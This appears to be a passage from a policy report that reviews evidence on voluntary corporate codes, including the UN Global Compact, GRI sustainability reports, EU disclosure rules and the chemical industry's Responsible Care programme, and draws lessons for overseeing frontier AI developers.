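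A company can also avoid the questions by uploading its own sustainability report. Members of UN Global Compact Network Switzerland & Liechtenstein chose this option for 37.5% of their reports. Many companies do so because they already publish a long report for investors, but the option also suits a company that would have to tick the lowest box for many questions. In its *Communication on Progress*, UN Global Compact Network Italy says it expects the questionnaire to become the only option eventually. Companies that joined in the second half of 2025 may also keep their first report private.

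### Why a simple comparison misleads

Because companies decide for themselves whether to join the Compact, simply comparing the conduct of members and non-members can give a badly wrong answer about its effect.

Suppose 100 companies are scored on their conduct from 0 to 100. Fifty careful companies score 70 and fifty careless ones score 40. Fifty of the companies then join a new code that has no effect on conduct. If we compare members with non-members, the code's apparent effect depends entirely on which companies joined.

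| Who joins | Members' average | Non-members' average | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 careful, 10 careless | 64 | 46 | +18 | 0 |
| 25 careful, 25 careless | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 careful, 40 careless | 46 | 64 | −18 | 0 |

In the top row, the useless code looks very effective because careful companies joined it for the recognition. In the bottom row, the same code looks harmful because of adverse selection, with less careful companies more likely to join.

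A better method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In the top row, if a new law raised every company's score by 5 points over three years, members would go from 64 to 69 and non-members from 46 to 51. Both groups would gain the same amount, so the method would correctly estimate the code's effect as zero. If the code also added 3 points, members would reach 72 and the estimate would be 3.

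The method still fails if the companies that join were already changing course. A company with a new environmental director might join the Compact and clean up its factories in the same year, and the director's work would be attributed to the Compact. Another company might join because it expects a scandal, which would then be wrongly blamed on the Compact. Comparisons of AI developers that file Hiroshima reports with those that do not will have the same problem, and far fewer companies to compare.

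### American companies after joining

In the most careful study of members' conduct, Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the Compact. They used ratings by analysts at the firm KLD, who recorded "strengths" and "concerns" for each company every year.

The difference between the two ratings is central to the study because Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as easy to gain and concerns as hard to remove. A company could earn an environmental strength by having a recycling or pollution programme, even if it did not work well. The definition of the clean energy strength included acknowledging that climate change affected the business. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions, trouble with regulators and major controversies over labour conditions at suppliers. To support the distinction, Berliner and Prakash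 cite earlier research by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who found that KLD's environmental concerns were associated with actual pollution and legal violations, while its strengths were not.

Companies that later joined the Compact already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. After they joined, both rose further relative to the change among non-members. In the most easily interpreted version of the analysis, membership was associated with about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns per company. Half a concern is a sizeable change, since 83% of the sample had none.

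The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. They matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profitability, which made both increases about a third smaller. They also tested whether analysts paid more attention to members. Analysts seemed to scrutinize members' strengths more closely, but not their concerns. In one statistical model, the rise in strengths disappeared and the rise in concerns became less certain, but concerns did not fall in any version of the analysis.

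They also used the number of Compact members among other companies in the same industry to predict who would join. This assumes that companies imitate their peers and that a rival's membership cannot affect a company's own pollution. The second assumption is open to question, because growing public criticism of an industry might well lead to both more members and more concerns, without either causing the other.

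The study is therefore good evidence that joining did not reduce the expensive problems of large American companies in those years. It is weaker evidence that joining made those problems worse, because that result depends on 42 companies, some of which may have joined when they expected trouble. Berliner and Prakash also caution that their results may not apply to small companies or to other countries.

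### Higher scores in Spain, France and Japan

Ortas and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They paired 198 members in Spain, France and Japan with 198 non-members of similar size and finances in the same countries and industries, and compared their ratings from 2008 to 2013. On scales from 0 to 100, members scored about 34 points higher on social performance, 24 on environmental performance and 20 on governance.

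Ortas and colleagues conclude that commitment to the Compact improves performance, but their design cannot show this. They did not match companies on earlier ratings or compare members before and after joining, so the gap may have existed before the members joined, as in the top row of the table. Membership involves a letter, a fee and an annual report, which are unlikely to have produced a 34-point gap, about as large as the typical spread of social scores across the whole sample.

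The ratings covered emissions, but companies also scored higher for using "best management practices", which are closer to KLD's strengths than to its concerns. On this reading the two studies are compatible, since both found that members had more of the policies and programmes that analysts reward.

Smaller studies that Berliner and Prakash review follow a similar pattern. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely to have an internal human rights policy. Among the 20 largest carmakers and utilities, they were more likely to publish reports that follow Global Reporting Initiative standards. But among the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, membership made no difference to human rights due diligence. None of these studies dealt with the selection problem.

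### Answering allegations

Thrall measured whether companies reply in public when someone accuses them of abusing human rights, because replying is somewhat burdensome but fully under a company's control. Writing a policy is too easy to prove much, while working conditions at thousands of suppliers may take many years to change.

The data came from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO that collects allegations from unions, local groups and other NGOs. When a company has not answered an allegation, the centre asks it for a response and publishes the response or reports that the company gave none. Thrall used 1,515 such requests to companies in the Forbes 2000. Most concerned obscure allegations that the company could have safely ignored.

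Compact members were at least 14.6 percentage points more likely than non-members to reply to allegations, with a margin of error from about 5 to 24 points. The main analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. Thrall also checked allegations that named at least four companies, to compare members and non-members facing the same accusation from the same accuser, and members were still more likely to reply. A new chief executive who believes in answering critics and also brings the company into the Compact could still produce the pattern. Thrall tried to address this by predicting membership from a company's country and industry, much as Berliner and Prakash did, and the same doubt applies.

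Thrall's explanation is that the UN's name makes it safer to reply, because a member can present the alleged abuse as a lapse in an otherwise responsible record. Many members mentioned the Compact in their replies even when it had nothing to do with the allegation. One of them, GCM Resources, whose planned coal mine in Bangladesh led to a complaint to the British contact point, wrote that it continued to "embrace, support and enact" the Compact's principles.

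A reply counts in this study even if it denies everything, but some replies had consequences. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany answered an allegation about gems from Burma by saying that importing them was legal. NGOs seized on the answer, and two days later the company announced that it would stop. In 2013 the trading company Daewoo International acknowledged using Uzbek cotton, which an NGO had linked to forced labour, and described its efforts against the practice. These admissions were specific and unfavourable, and outsiders could act on them. Both were made in response to accusations, and neither appeared in a Communication on Progress.

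### Testing the charge of bluewashing

"Bluewashing", a reference to the UN's blue flag, means using the UN's name to distract people from a poor record. NGOs have made this charge against the Compact since its launch in 2000. The charge combines a claim about why companies join with a claim about what they do afterwards.

The evidence on why companies join is mixed. The American companies that joined already had more concerns than others, which fits the idea that they wanted protection from criticism. But they also had more strengths, so the Compact did not simply attract the worst companies. Replies like the one from GCM Resources show that companies use the UN's name to defend themselves, but not that they joined for that purpose.

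The evidence on conduct supports the critics more clearly. Berliner and Prakash found improvements only where they cost little. Ortas and colleagues report favourable results, but these could reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of membership. Thrall's result is the best evidence against the strongest form of the charge, because members replied to accusers more often than non-members did, and replying carries some risk. But that result concerns openness, and a company can reply to accusations without changing how it runs its factories.

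Easy improvements can still be useful. A written human rights policy gives outsiders something to hold a company to, as the complaint against Trovicor showed, and a public reply can bring a small union's allegation to people who would not otherwise have heard of it. But these improvements are weak evidence of how a company behaves, since KLD's ratings of environmental strengths had no link to pollution.

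Berliner and Prakash call the Compact's design inadequate but think it could become the basis for a stricter programme. They acknowledge that tougher monitoring would cost money and drive some members away. The UN Global Compact itself accepts that voluntary action is not enough on human rights and environmental due diligence, and supports a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. All the studies use data from before 2023, so they cannot show whether the questionnaire has helped.

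### What removal for silence disciplines

The threat of removal gets companies to file. About four-fifths of members had reported by the 2026 deadline or were not yet due to report, and the Indian network reports a submission rate of 95.8%. Removal also clears the list of companies that have lost interest or closed. The same rule might have more force in a field as small as frontier AI, because journalists would notice if a leading developer dropped off a list of two dozen names, while few people notice when one company drops off a list of 23,000.

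Removal from the Compact is weak evidence of how a company behaves. When the Compact removed the 335 companies in 2006, it acknowledged that a company that did not report might still be applying the principles. A company can also keep its place with a report that contains almost nothing. It has to answer every mandatory question, but many of the available answers amount to "no" or "none". The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) tells companies that their report is complete once they submit it and will appear online within a few minutes, which leaves no time for anyone to assess it. The guide also suggests replacing a file added by mistake with a blank PDF, so the system apparently does not check whether a document has any content.

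The Compact has a separate procedure for allegations of "systematic or egregious" abuse. Its office screens out frivolous complaints, asks the company for written comments and may offer to help settle the matter or refer the parties to the OECD's contact points. Refusing to respond is again the easiest offence to punish, since a company that won't discuss the allegation for two months may be listed as non-communicating. The Compact removes a company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, normally after the company admits it or a court or similar body finds the company guilty. It also reserves the right to remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation.

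The procedure produces much less public information than a complaint to a contact point, which usually ends in a published statement. The Compact asks everyone involved to say nothing in public until the matter is resolved. Berliner and Prakash noted that members' listings on the Compact's website showed neither complaints nor their outcomes. The listings did show when a company had missed a deadline.

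## Sustainability reports under the Global Reporting Initiative

Compact members may upload a long sustainability report instead of answering the questionnaire. These reports often follow the rules of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit founded in Boston in 1997 and now based in Amsterdam. *Sustainability reports as simulacra?* (Boiral, 2013) cites a 2008 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which almost 80% of the sustainability reports from the world's largest companies used GRI guidelines. Researchers have compared these reports with outside evidence about the same companies, so we can estimate how much the companies leave out.

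### Indicators and grades

GRI's *Sustainability Reporting Guidelines* cover organisations of any size, sector or location. They consist of general principles and a list of indicators, each covering one subject, such as water use or corruption. The 2006 version, which applied to the reports Boiral studied, had 79 indicators for all industries, another 13 for mining companies and another 14 for oil and gas companies.

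Some indicators cover matters that can reflect badly on a company. One covers incidents of discrimination and what the company did about them, and another covers breaches of advertising rules. Under the principles, companies should also give a balanced picture that includes negative results, and report all their significant effects in the period.

Under the 2006 guidelines, reports could carry a grade, called an application level. A company had to report on at least 10 indicators for a C and at least 20 for a B. For an A, it had to report on every core indicator or explain why it had left any out. A plus sign after the letter meant that an outside party had checked the report.

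The letters measured how many questions a company answered, not whether the answers were true. A company could claim an A even if all its answers were misleading. Nine answers were too few for even a C, however honest they were. Companies also overstated their coverage. Baker, in *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn’t the scandal*, relays a finding from Vienna University that 86% of companies claimed to have answered the main workforce indicators, but only 11% had fully met their requirements.

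GRI has since dropped the letters. Its current standards (GRI, 2021) list what a company must do before it can describe its report as "in accordance" with them.

### What outside assurance examines

Assurance is a check of a report by an outside firm, usually an accountant or a consultancy, which publishes a short statement of its conclusion. There are two levels. For limited assurance, the firm mainly questions staff and looks for figures that seem unusual, then states that it found no sign of a serious error. Reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit. The firm tests the underlying records more deeply and gives an opinion that the information is correct.

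The company hires and pays the assurer, and often chooses which figures the assurer checks. If a mining company reports 12 spills, the assurer might compare that number with the mines' logs. The assurer is much less likely to discover a spill that nobody logged, or to object that the report omits a lawsuit. An assurer who took GRI's principles of balance and completeness seriously would look for such omissions, which would require searching outside the company's records.

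Boiral reviews other common criticisms, including conflicts of interest, executives' control over the process and the absence of the people whom the company affects.

### Boiral's counter-account

A counter-account describes a company's conduct using sources the company does not control. Boiral used counter-accounts to find what the highest-graded reports left out.

The sample was every mining and energy report for 2007 with an A or A+ on GRI's official list, as it stood in 2009. It covered 23 companies, 12 in mining and 11 in energy, including BP, Shell, Rio Tinto and Petrobras. The reports ran to about 2,700 pages in total, and 19 of them had an A+.

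Five researchers then searched news databases, newspapers, government documents and NGO websites for harmful events involving these companies in 2007. They kept an event only if it was significant, well documented, covered by at least one GRI indicator and mentioned by at least two independent sources. This left 116 events, including spills, workplace deaths, price-fixing cases and conflicts with local residents. The researchers looked for each event in the company's report, first under the relevant indicator and then, if they found no clear account there, by searching the whole document for names and places.

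The companies had clearly reported only 10% of the events and left out 54% entirely. The reports touched on the other 36%, but were so vague or one-sided that a reader could hardly have recognised the problem. Boiral's abstract describes both the 54% and the 36% as "not reported", which makes the result sound a little worse than it was.

BP gave one of the clear accounts, stating that it had paid a $12 million fine over its operations in Alaska and was on probation. The German energy company RWE was less direct about a European Commission investigation into whether it had illegally kept competitors out of a regional gas market. In its report, RWE stressed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run the networks.

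Shell had the most omissions, including a French case about fixing the price of kerosene on the island of Réunion and a British complaint about an advertisement that linked oil sands to sustainable development. The American mining company Newmont left out accusations of polluted drinking water and threats to campaigners at its Yanacocha mine in Peru, but devoted a special section to the mine's work on human rights.

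The photographs followed the same pattern. Most of the 1,258 related to sustainability showed subjects like forests, smiling children and tree planting. Only ten photographs in all the reports clearly showed pollution. Petrobras disclosed 86 spills in its text but illustrated the subject with a photograph of a spill-response drill.

### Objections to the method

The most serious objection is that some facts about 2007 became public only later. Boiral deliberately included investigations that appeared after the year ended, and the official documents cited for Shell's kerosene and advertising cases date from 2008. A company that finished its report early in 2008 might reasonably have waited for the outcome of a case, although it could still have mentioned that the case was open.

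Some of the events were also unproven allegations. Boiral argues that GRI expects companies to respond to serious criticism even when they consider it unfair. That is a fair reading of the guidelines, but omitting a disputed lawsuit is less serious than omitting a confirmed spill, and the count gives both the same weight.

Telling a partial account from a clear one takes judgement, and Boiral gives no figure for how often two readers agreed. The study also looked only at sustainability reports, so a company that described a lawsuit in its financial accounts would count as having left it out. These problems could change the 10% figure somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why more than half of the events were missing altogether.

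Boiral acknowledges that the results may not hold elsewhere, since they come from 23 companies in two controversial industries in a single year. The study shows that a top grade did not guarantee candour, but it cannot show whether the guidelines made reports better or worse, because it did not compare these companies with any that did not use GRI.

A different limitation probably makes the results too favourable to the companies. A counter-account can include only events that outsiders already know about. Companies gain less from hiding these events, because readers can find them in a newspaper. If companies still leave out half of them, they may well leave out a larger share of the events that only they know about.

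### Repeating the procedure

Nothing in the method is specific to mining or to GRI. With a few precautions against the objections above, it can test any reporting regime:

1. Choose a period and collect all the reports that cover it, or all those with the highest grade.
2. List the serious events of the period from courts, regulators, journalists and complainants, preferably before reading the reports. Require two independent sources for each event, and record when it became public.
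3. Keep only events that the regime's own questions cover and that were public before the report came out.
4. Have two people separately classify each event as clearly reported, partly reported or missing.
5. Publish the full list with the percentages, and let the companies dispute individual entries.

The third step ensures that companies aren't blamed for leaving out information the regime didn't ask for. An AI incident such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face could go on the list only if the regime asks about security incidents. If this step removes many serious events, the problem is with the regime's questions.

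The work is slow. It took Boiral's team almost two years, though they spent much of that time on the photographs and on entering the answers to every indicator. Other researchers have used the approach since. QCBS's publication list, *Olivier Boiral*, includes a 2021 counter-account on possible bluewashing by "alleged sustainability leaders".

### Measuring selective disclosure

Counter-accounts work best for events. For routine pollution, researchers can instead compare the number of figures a company publishes with the share of its damage that those figures cover.

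Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, summarise a study that did this for 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, an earlier version of the study, describe the measure in detail. It uses estimates by Trucost, a firm that calculates the environmental damage companies cause and sells the results to investors and others. For each company, Trucost lists the relevant pollutants and natural resources and puts a dollar value on the damage from each. The score is the difference between two ratios:

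selective disclosure = (indicators disclosed ÷ all relevant indicators) − (damage from disclosed indicators ÷ damage from all relevant indicators)

Suppose a company has two relevant indicators. Its arsenic releases cause $700,000 of damage a year and its greenhouse gases cause $300,000.

| Figures the company publishes | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases only | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
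| Arsenic only | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive score means the company looks more open than it is, because it has published the less harmful figures. A company that publishes nothing gets the same zero as one that publishes everything, so the score does not measure openness. When Marquis and Toffel removed the companies that had published nothing, their main results barely changed.

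The average score was −0.10, so the typical company did not favour its more harmless figures. Scores varied widely, from −0.94 to +0.63.

### Where scrutiny makes a difference

Marquis and Toffel found that companies that caused more environmental damage hid less. Their scores were lower, by about 0.10 for each one-standard-deviation increase in damage (measured on a logarithmic scale). Marquis and Toffel suggest that activists and journalists watch heavy polluters closely, so these companies are more likely to get caught if they publish only the flattering figures.

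Differences between countries give this explanation some support. More environmental NGOs or stronger civil liberties in a company's home country made no overall difference, but each strengthened the link between heavy pollution and less selective reporting, by between a tenth and a sixth per standard deviation. Companies in countries with more international connections also reported less selectively, although this result disappeared under one alternative statistical method. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange averaged −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest, perhaps because they were already used to stricter disclosure on those exchanges.

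There is a less flattering explanation for part of the pattern. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in industries such as steel and cement, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a very low score, even if it is only following industry practice. The analysis allowed for differences between broad industries, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it.

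Trucost also estimated damage from a company's revenue in each industry, so a clean steel mill would get the same figure as a dirty one with equal revenue. The "worst polluters" are therefore the companies with the most business in polluting industries, and they may not be the most careless. Marquis and Toffel acknowledge that they could not observe companies' motives and that some selective disclosure may be accidental.

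The two studies examined different kinds of information, so these results may not contradict Boiral's, even though mining and oil companies are among the heaviest polluters. Companies routinely publish a yearly total for carbon dioxide, and their rivals publish the same figure. But a company has to decide each time whether to mention a lawsuit or a fatal accident, and describing one draws attention to a specific failure. Petrobras, for example, could report its number of spills and still say little about any one of them.

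Marquis and Toffel suggest that GRI and the Global Compact could use such findings to decide where to require outside checks. For example, the two initiatives could exempt companies that already face strict stock exchange disclosure rules and concentrate on those that face little scrutiny at home.

### Assurance and the law in Europe

Some evidence suggests that assurance improves the content of reports. Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012), cited by Marquis and Toffel, compared large Australian companies and found that those with assured reports made better environmental disclosures. But companies choose whether to pay for assurance, and more careful companies may be more likely to buy it. An outside party had checked the 19 A+ reports in Boiral's sample, yet the sample as a whole left out most of the harmful events. Both findings make sense if assurers mainly correct what a company has written.

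The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish sustainability reports and have them assured. This requirement removes one weakness of voluntary codes, because a company with a poor record cannot opt out.

In 2026 the EU reduced that duty considerably. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains that EU companies now have to report only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the same law removed sector-specific standards and gave companies wider rights to withhold information.

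In July the European Commission adopted shorter reporting standards with over 60% fewer mandatory items. EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) puts the expected saving at more than 30% of each company's reporting costs. The revised standards came into force on 10 November and apply to financial years beginning in 2027 or later, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*.

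Shorter reports can be nearly as informative if most of the deleted items concerned minor effects, just as the company in the example above loses little credibility by omitting a harmless pollutant. The wider right to withhold information is more worrying, because companies have most reason to withhold unfavourable facts. The EU has also limited what information large companies may request from their smaller suppliers, so a clothing brand may know less about the factories where most of the harm occurs.

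Assurance of the reports will also stay limited. The original directive left room to require the stricter "reasonable" assurance later, but the EU has now dropped that option (The Brussels Times, *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, 2026). In November the Commission began consulting on how assurers should carry out limited assurance.

The EU's rules for foreign multinationals are still unsettled. They apply to groups with more than €450 million in EU turnover and a large enough subsidiary or branch there, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Business Quarter's *Europe reconsiders overseas sustainability reporting requirements* (2026) reported on 3 December that the EU's standard setters were reconsidering what these groups should disclose.

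### Uses of an incomplete report

Most research on sustainability reporting takes a more favourable view than Boiral does, and even an incomplete report has practical uses, including for the company itself. To publish a worldwide figure for spills, a company has to get every site to count them in the same way. Managers can then see which sites have the most spills, even if the report mentions no lawsuits.

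Investors can also ask a company for figures missing from its report. Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway company that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, which looks impressive, but the other five cause 49% of the damage. A reader with the full list of 27 can see which five are missing.

A published figure also gives outsiders a baseline for testing later claims. Petrobras reported 86 spills for 2007, more than the year before, so it could not easily have claimed the following year that spills were falling. Such comparisons work only if the company keeps counting the same things in the same way.

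Even a vague statement can help readers find more information. The mining company BHP Billiton reported receiving notice of an alleged breach of the OECD Guidelines at the Cerrejón coal mine in Colombia. It did not explain what the mine had allegedly done to local people, but a reader who knew about the complaint could look up the complainants' version.

Boiral proposes requiring every report to list the year's main harmful events and respond to outside criticism. The 23 companies had an average of about five such events each, so this would have added only a few pages to reports that averaged more than 100.

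## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme for safety, health and the environment. National trade associations run it, and in the United States and Canada a company has to adopt it to belong to the association. It is the closest match for frontier AI among the older codes, because large companies handle a hazardous technology and deal with governments through a trade body, as AI developers do through the Frontier Model Forum. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions by law since 1987, whether or not their owners follow the code, so researchers could evaluate the programme using data it did not produce.

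### From a one-page statement to a global charter

The programme originated before the Bhopal disaster, in 1979, when the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how slowly companies accepted it. A dozen members signed in 1983, after the extent of the chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State became clearer. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as a standard of care after an accident.

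In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership. A poll showing wide public distrust of the industry had also helped persuade members, who hoped voluntary action would prevent stricter laws. Task forces of company experts then drafted six detailed codes, and a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each code several times.

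The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified its own version in October 1989 for similar reasons. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The British association also adopted the programme in 1989 and later made it compulsory for members, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000).

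The industry launched a Global Charter in 2006. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) now reports programmes in about 70 economies and says the chief executives of nearly 700 companies support the charter. More than 90 of the world's 100 largest chemical companies have signed it, whereas most of the largest multinationals have not joined the Global Compact.

### One reputation for a whole industry

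In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how opinions of the company changed with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had specific views about Dow, but people further away judged it by their view of the chemical industry as a whole, so Dow's own good conduct made almost no difference to their opinion. The Canadian association's president warned that if a paint company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush".

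Companies that share a reputation are tempted to free ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each can spend $5 million on safety. Each company's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $1 million to each of the ten. If all ten spend, each gains $10 million, or $5 million after subtracting what it spent. A company that spends nothing while the other nine spend still gains $9 million, so it does better by leaving the work to them, and if all ten reason this way, none of them spends anything.

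A very large company may work to improve the industry's reputation even if smaller companies contribute nothing. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which has so much at stake in that reputation that improving it could be worthwhile regardless. To get other companies to contribute, an association can make the code a condition of membership, but a company can still join and make little effort, or stay outside and benefit from the industry's better reputation and the association's lobbying.

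A chemical association can protect its members' reputations by changing what the public thinks, without reducing any pollution. Responsible Care seems to have helped members in this way. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies rose after a major industry crisis and fell after the association created the programme. That result does not show whether the members had become safer.

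### Rules without penalties

The first American version had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. These described what companies should do, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

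Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a form signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was cautious partly because competition law often limits how far rival companies can punish each other.

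### Emissions of members and non-members

King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme in 2000. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, the US Environmental Protection Agency's collection of yearly reports from factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. The factories report their own emissions, but reporting is mandatory for both members and non-members of the programme. King and Lenox note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

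The study followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. It then calculated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

Member companies had higher emissions than expected for their size and line of business, and they were concentrated in dirtier lines of business. Adverse selection may not explain this, because most of them had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

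Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, the average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members, compared with about 2 points among members. Members also fell behind on the measure that adjusts for size and line of business, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the code did not speed up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

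Another possibility, which King and Lenox raise, is that the code improved the conduct of companies outside it, because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade. Without the public register's figures for non-members, people might have attributed this decline to the code.

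### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox could not separate the effect of the code from the kind of company that joins. They also distrust one figure used in the earlier estimates of plant size, the ratio of a factory's output this year to its output last year. A factory whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter this ratio in the register as 0.8, 8 or 80.

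To solve this, they looked for factors that influence whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work, but the pressure in New Jersey does not clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when conditions elsewhere lead their owners to join, the code is probably the cause.

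The method assumes that Dow does not apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. If it did, the code would look better than it was, so this weakness cannot explain an unfavourable result. For companies with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed. These predictors are less convincing because long-standing members may differ from other companies in ways that also affect pollution.

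In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In a simple comparison, members' pollution was roughly 20% higher than nonmembers'. Correcting for differences in who joined reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, so those differences explained most of it.

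The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, and its results were worse for the code. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The size of the increase depends on the sample and the method, but neither version found the reduction the code was supposed to bring.

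### Accidents before outside audits

The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Their data covered accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report by law.

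A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the code, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller figure is easier to believe, because the larger one implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 a year, almost four times the actual rate at other plants. Members' plants may well be more dangerous, but that is a very large difference to infer from 304 accidents, and the result barely met a lenient standard of statistical significance.

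In a presentation of the work, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety. The code encouraged this by making chief executives sign the yearly form and discuss their records with their peers. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might get no return on the investment. On this account, the code worked where companies already had their own reason to improve.

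### Compulsory certification

After the first studies, the American association stopped relying on self-assessment. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King recalls that the industry at first resisted the findings and then responded constructively. He cites a federal government report that credits this research with a direct role in the reforms. If so, the public emissions register helped to change the code as well as allowing researchers to judge it.

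Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the new system in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The association announced it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, and every member had to complete an outside audit by the end of 2007. Independent auditors visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the member must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting safety and environmental goals and tracking its progress, but they do not certify that its emissions are below any particular level.

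The final version of the study (Vidovic and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in emissions from 1996 to 2010 at 821 plants inside and outside the code. On average, it found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found that certification had no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

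The 2013 draft contains some hints of a benefit. Members' emissions fell further below those of other plants in 2009 and 2010, which could mean that audits take several years to work. But those were also years of recession and recovery, when output may have changed differently at large and small plants. The studies cannot show whether the audits drove bad performers out of the programme, because Vidovic and colleagues excluded plants that joined or left it.

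### What else changed after 2002

The before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of verification, because the audits were not the only change. The association also replaced its old codes with a single management system, introduced a compulsory security programme, required members to publish environmental data and set up a procedure for dealing with companies that fell short. All of these changes should have helped members to improve, so if anything they would have made the audits look more effective than they were.

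Changes in the law could have had the opposite effect. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. By the time audits began, the law required non-members to do most of the same things, so even a well-run code could make less difference. Companies also had three years' notice of the audits, and the researchers counted those years as "before" certification. Any improvements companies made early would therefore have reduced the apparent effect of certification.

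Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also uses outside auditors, are more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues review two of the most systematic, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. The American chemical companies could choose a certificate that combined Responsible Care with ISO 14001, so the audit procedure alone probably does not explain the difference in results. Plants that volunteer for an audit may be more committed than plants whose trade association requires one.

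The chemical record therefore suggests that audits of management systems achieve little. It is weaker evidence about whether verifying results would work. An auditor can confirm that a plant sets targets and reviews them every year even if the targets are modest and emissions stay the same. Verifying the emissions would require measuring them at the chimney. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be having an outside laboratory repeat its tests.

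### The industry's own figures

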